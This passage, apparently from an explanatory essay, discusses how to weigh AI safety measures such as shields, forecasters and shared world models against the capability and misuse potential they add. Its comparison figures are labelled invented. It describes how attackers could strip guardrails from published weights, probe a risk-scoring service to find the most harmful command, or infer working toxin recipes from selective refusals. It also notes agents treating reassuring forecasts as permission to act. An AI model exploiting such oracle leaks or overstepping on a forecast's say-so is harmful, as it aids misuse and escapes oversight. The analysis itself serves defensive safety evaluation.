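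The prediction scores help explain why the robot's behaviour changed. If collisions had fallen with no change in prediction error, the likely explanation would be that the robot had just become more cautious. But prediction scores cannot replace collision counts. *Towards Safe World Models* concludes that accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter when the agent observes its surroundings, evaluates a plan or carries it out.

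For a language-model agent, removing the constraint means testing a version that does not refuse, because a refusal would look like an inability to plan. Reversing the cost would mean giving that version harmful goals in a simulated environment.

The choice of prediction score also matters. Suppose 5% of a robot's trips end in a collision. One forecaster gives every trip a 5% risk, while another gives a 100% risk to the trips that will end in a collision and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that collisions happen as often as they forecast. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, is 0.0475 for the first and 0 for the second, because it also rewards knowing which trips are dangerous. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. Better calibration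 may therefore make a robot safer without teaching it much that an attacker could use, since a robot that knows when it is unsure can slow down.

A second baseline can be what the company would have built without the safety work. Suppose next year's robot would have scored 64% on planning and 38% on misuse. The safety work then brings some of the gain forward by a year, but its lasting effect is only two points on planning and seven on misuse. The company should report both comparisons, since the second depends on a guess about its own plans.

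### What each design leaves in the agent

The same procedure can compare different ways of making the robot safe. These figures are also invented. The last column shows what an attacker could do with both the agent and its safety component.

| Design | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Planning score, agent alone | Misuse score, agent alone | Misuse score, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 12 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
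| External shield with hand-written rules | 7 | 60% | 30% | 31% |
| Separate forecaster with restricted access | 5 | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Narrow hazard model inside the agent | 6 | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Shared general model | 4 | 66% | 45% | 45% |

An external shield with rules written by an engineer adds almost nothing to the agent, so it is a good first choice when the dangers are familiar. A narrow hazard model, which might predict only stopping distances and collisions, does little for general planning but would help someone who wants to cause collisions.

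A separate forecaster prevents more collisions than the shield, and the agent still learns nothing about how to plan. This advantage lasts only while the forecaster is secure, because an attacker who obtained the whole system would find it nearly as useful as the shared general model. If the developer published the agent and the forecaster had a 10% chance of leaking, the misuse score would rise by an expected 1.4 points, compared with 15 points for publishing an agent with the shared model.

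Separate forecasters have practical drawbacks. A robot that loses its connection to the forecaster gets no forecasts, perhaps while crossing a tram line. An agent can also treat a reassuring forecast as permission to act, as some did in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A forecaster that can only block actions, not approve them, would reduce this second problem.

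A shared general model makes most sense for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar dangers on its own. For an office agent that is always online, a separate forecaster is usually better, because the agent can wait for an answer and the developer can control who else can query the forecaster.

### Papers, services and weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back. Anyone can then remove the guardrails, and further training may restore knowledge that the developer tried to leave out. The relevant misuse score for a published model is therefore the one measured with every removable safeguard gone.

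Withholding a safety forecaster also has drawbacks. Smaller companies may not be able to build their own, and outside researchers can't check the model for errors. Guaranteed safe AI depends on people being able to audit the world model. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors full access, let other companies use the forecaster as an online service, and publish the method and overall results. The list of situations in which the forecaster predicts the most harm should stay private.

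Even an online service can leak knowledge. If it returns an exact risk score, an attacker could submit thousands of harmless-looking commands and pick the one with the highest score. Returning only "allowed" or "blocked", and limiting the number of queries, would slow this down. Users could also learn from refusals if LawZero's system withheld its answer only for toxin recipes that were likely to work, because each refusal would identify a promising recipe. To prevent this, the system would have to refuse all questions about toxin recipes, including recipes that would fail.

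### How the accounts could mislead

Small gains in capability are hard to measure. Suppose planning scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of three points, and the developer trains five copies of each version. The difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the one-point gain from the narrow hazard model could easily be zero or five. The ratio of collisions avoided to points gained is even less reliable. With six fewer collisions, it is six if the true gain is one point but only 1.2 if the true gain is five. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 70 runs of each version.

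Because no company will train a frontier model 140 times for this purpose, developers could make many copies of one trained model and run only the safety training separately on each copy, which is usually much cheaper. They should also report the changes in safety and capability separately, with their margins of error, and calculate the ratio only when the capability gain is clearly above zero.

Incentives may be a bigger problem than noise. Ren and colleagues point out that companies want to look responsible, researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and work by well-known safety teams is often automatically labeled safety work. A team could also make its ratio look better by choosing a planning test that is too easy to show improvement. Ren and colleagues doubt that voluntary norms will prevent this. In image recognition, for example, researchers proposed robustness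 measures that controlled for capability, but later work went back to measures that did not. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the tests before seeing any results, and should include misuse tests even when the developer expects no change.

Focusing on capability gains could also lead a company to reject worthwhile safety measures. In the invented comparison, the external shield adds the least capability, but it leaves seven collisions per 1,000 deliveries, compared with four for the shared general model. A company that chose the shield to make its robot less useful to an attacker would be accepting three more collisions per 1,000 deliveries. That could be right if the company planned to publish the weights, but it would be hard to justify if the robot's software were well protected and few people had reason to steal it.
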